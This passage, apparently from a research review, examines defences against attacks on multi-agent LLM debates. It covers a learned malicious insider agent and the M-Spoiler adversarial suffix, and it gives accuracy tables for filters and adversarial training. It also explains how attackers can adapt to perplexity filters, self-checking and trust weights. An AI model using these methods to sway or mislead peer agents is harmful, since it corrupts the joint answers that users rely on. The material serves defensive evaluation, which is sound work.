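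An agent can resist the drift by keeping some weight on its original reasoning. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* includes instructions for a less agreeable agent, which should change its answer only if another agent shows that its reasoning is false. A similar instruction made Du and colleagues' debates longer and more accurate. But if every agent receives the instruction, the target does too, and it may then defend the attacker's answer even more stubbornly. In a two-agent system, that could turn some successful attacks into deadlocks without restoring the right answer.

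Deciding which agent deserves less weight is harder. Persistence is a poor guide, because an agent that is right should also hold its position. A record of past performance might help, but *MiniRep* (2026) notes that one is hard to build, because a debate produces one joint answer and no separate outcome for each agent. *MiniRep* therefore assesses agents on several signs in their behaviour within each round, and acts on those signs before the system combines the answers. This suits an attack like M-Spoiler, because the targeted agent may have a clean record until it receives the suffix.

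Ju and colleagues tested three filters that reduce an agent's influence to zero for a particular reader. The table shows the honest agents' percentage accuracy in the MMLU-Pro debates, and its last row gives the results of retraining the agents.

| Defence | No attack | Learned insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 25.4 |
| Each agent ignores the dissenting reply with the least support | 68.4 | 46.1 |
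| Each agent ignores replies less confident than its own | 67.9 | 32.3 |
| Each agent ignores the reply that a checking model rates lowest, if it rates below its own | 68.3 | 36.8 |
| Adversarial training | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The filters barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack, but even the best one restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the insider. Removing the least-supported reply works while no other agent agrees with the insider, but once an honest agent adopts the insider's answer, the least-supported reply may be a correct one.

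The confidence filter measures the probability that an agent's own model gives to the agent's stated answer. The insider must state a wrong option chosen in advance, so its confidence is usually low. But an honest agent filters out only replies less confident than its own. An uncertain agent, which is probably the easiest to persuade, will therefore still read the insider's argument.

In the consensus game, the confidence filter raised agreement from 45.8% to 71.5% when there was no attack, but with the insider present, agreement was about 14%, the same as with no defence. The checking model, another filter, lowered agreement to 25.1% even without an attack.

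In these tests, two of the filters removed at most one reply per reader, and there was only one insider. An altered question may mislead several agents at once. If a third of the agents run on the known model, a filter that removes one reply will miss most of the agents misled by the suffix.

### Training honest agents to keep their answers

Adversarial training changes the honest agents' model instead of restricting its input. Ju and colleagues ran their insider against the honest agents on training questions and saved each agent's input for every reply. They then looked up the same agent's reply at the same point in a debate without an attack.

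For each saved context, the model wrote at least four new replies. A reply counted as consistent if it gave the same answer as in the attack-free debate, and as swayed if it gave a different answer. In the film review example, if A answers Positive when C is honest, then after reading a malicious reply from C, an answer of Positive is consistent and Negative is swayed. Contexts that produced both kinds of reply gave 6,296 pairs, of which 5,652 were used for training.

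Training adjusts a small set of added weights to make the consistent reply $r^{+}$ more likely relative to the swayed reply $r^{-}$. For one pair in context $h$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(r^{+}\mid h)}{\pi_0(r^{+}\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi_\phi(r^{-}\mid h)}{\pi_0(r^{-}\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in the experiment, doubling the probability of the consistent reply and halving that of the swayed one lowers the loss to 0.63.

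Training raised accuracy under the insider's attack from 25.4% to 68.8%, almost what the original agents achieved without an attack. The agents had trained only against an earlier version of this insider, but their accuracy under P-RL also rose, from 42.8% to 68.1%, so they had learned something more general than how to recognise one attacker's phrases.

Without an attack, accuracy on the test questions rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. This is encouraging because the method never uses the correct answers, so an agent that was wrong in the attack-free debate learns to keep its wrong answer when the insider argues for another.

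Agents trained this way might also resist a peer that is right. Their accuracy without an attack suggests that this was not a serious problem, but that figure combines what agents knew at the start with what they learned during the debate. A better test would show a trained agent a sound argument against its wrong first answer and record how often it changes its mind. Ju and colleagues also tested this defence with only one honest model and on the same collection of questions that supplied the training debates. Whether the training makes agents worse at other work, such as writing or using tools, is unknown.

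Ju and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain the insider against any of the defences, including training. An insider with access to the group of trained agents could log its debates, rebuild the simulation and train a new policy. This might recover much of the attack's lost effect, or the trained agents might leave little to exploit.

The experiment also does not show how well the training would work against M-Spoiler. The training teaches agents to resist other agents' arguments, but not a suffix in the question itself. This could help an untargeted agent when the targeted agent persists in its answer. An attacker who could obtain the retrained model could also tune a new suffix on it.

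### What a sound test of a defended system reports

A low attack success rate means little unless we also know how often the defended system makes errors when nobody is attacking. Every input in M-Spoiler's default task is a harmful request, so a defence that made every agent answer "harmful" would cut the attack's success to zero, but it would also reject every legitimate request. The test therefore needs safe requests too. Liu and colleagues give no results on safe requests for self-checking, but Ju and colleagues do report accuracy without an attack for adversarial training.

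Comparing M-Spoiler with a one-turn baseline shows which part of the attack a defence weakens. If both attacks' success rates fall to near zero, the defence stops the suffix itself. If only M-Spoiler's rate falls towards the baseline's, as happened with Llama 3 under self-checking, the defence mainly reduces the extra effect of preparing the target for an objection.

Testing with one partner model is not enough, because self-checking looks useful with Llama 3, ineffective with Llama 2 and harmful with Vicuna. The test should include several partners from different developers, including current models, that neither the attacker nor the defender used in tuning. Results should be reported separately for each partner, because an average can hide a group that the defence made easier to mislead. Three random seeds are too few for most of these comparisons.

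The attacker must also be able to adapt to the defence. Against a perplexity filter, the attacker can penalise improbable text while tuning the suffix. Against self-checking, the attacker can include the check in the simulated debate. If the system uses trust weights, the attacker can give the simulated agents the same weights, and if the agents have had adversarial training, the attacker can use fresh transcripts from them. Each adapted attack should have at least as much computation as the original, since its objective is harder.

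Reporting results for both the original attack and one adapted to the defence shows how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence. If the adapted attack regains most of the success rate lost to the defence, the defence protects the system only while its design stays secret. The same comparison applies to concealing the topology.
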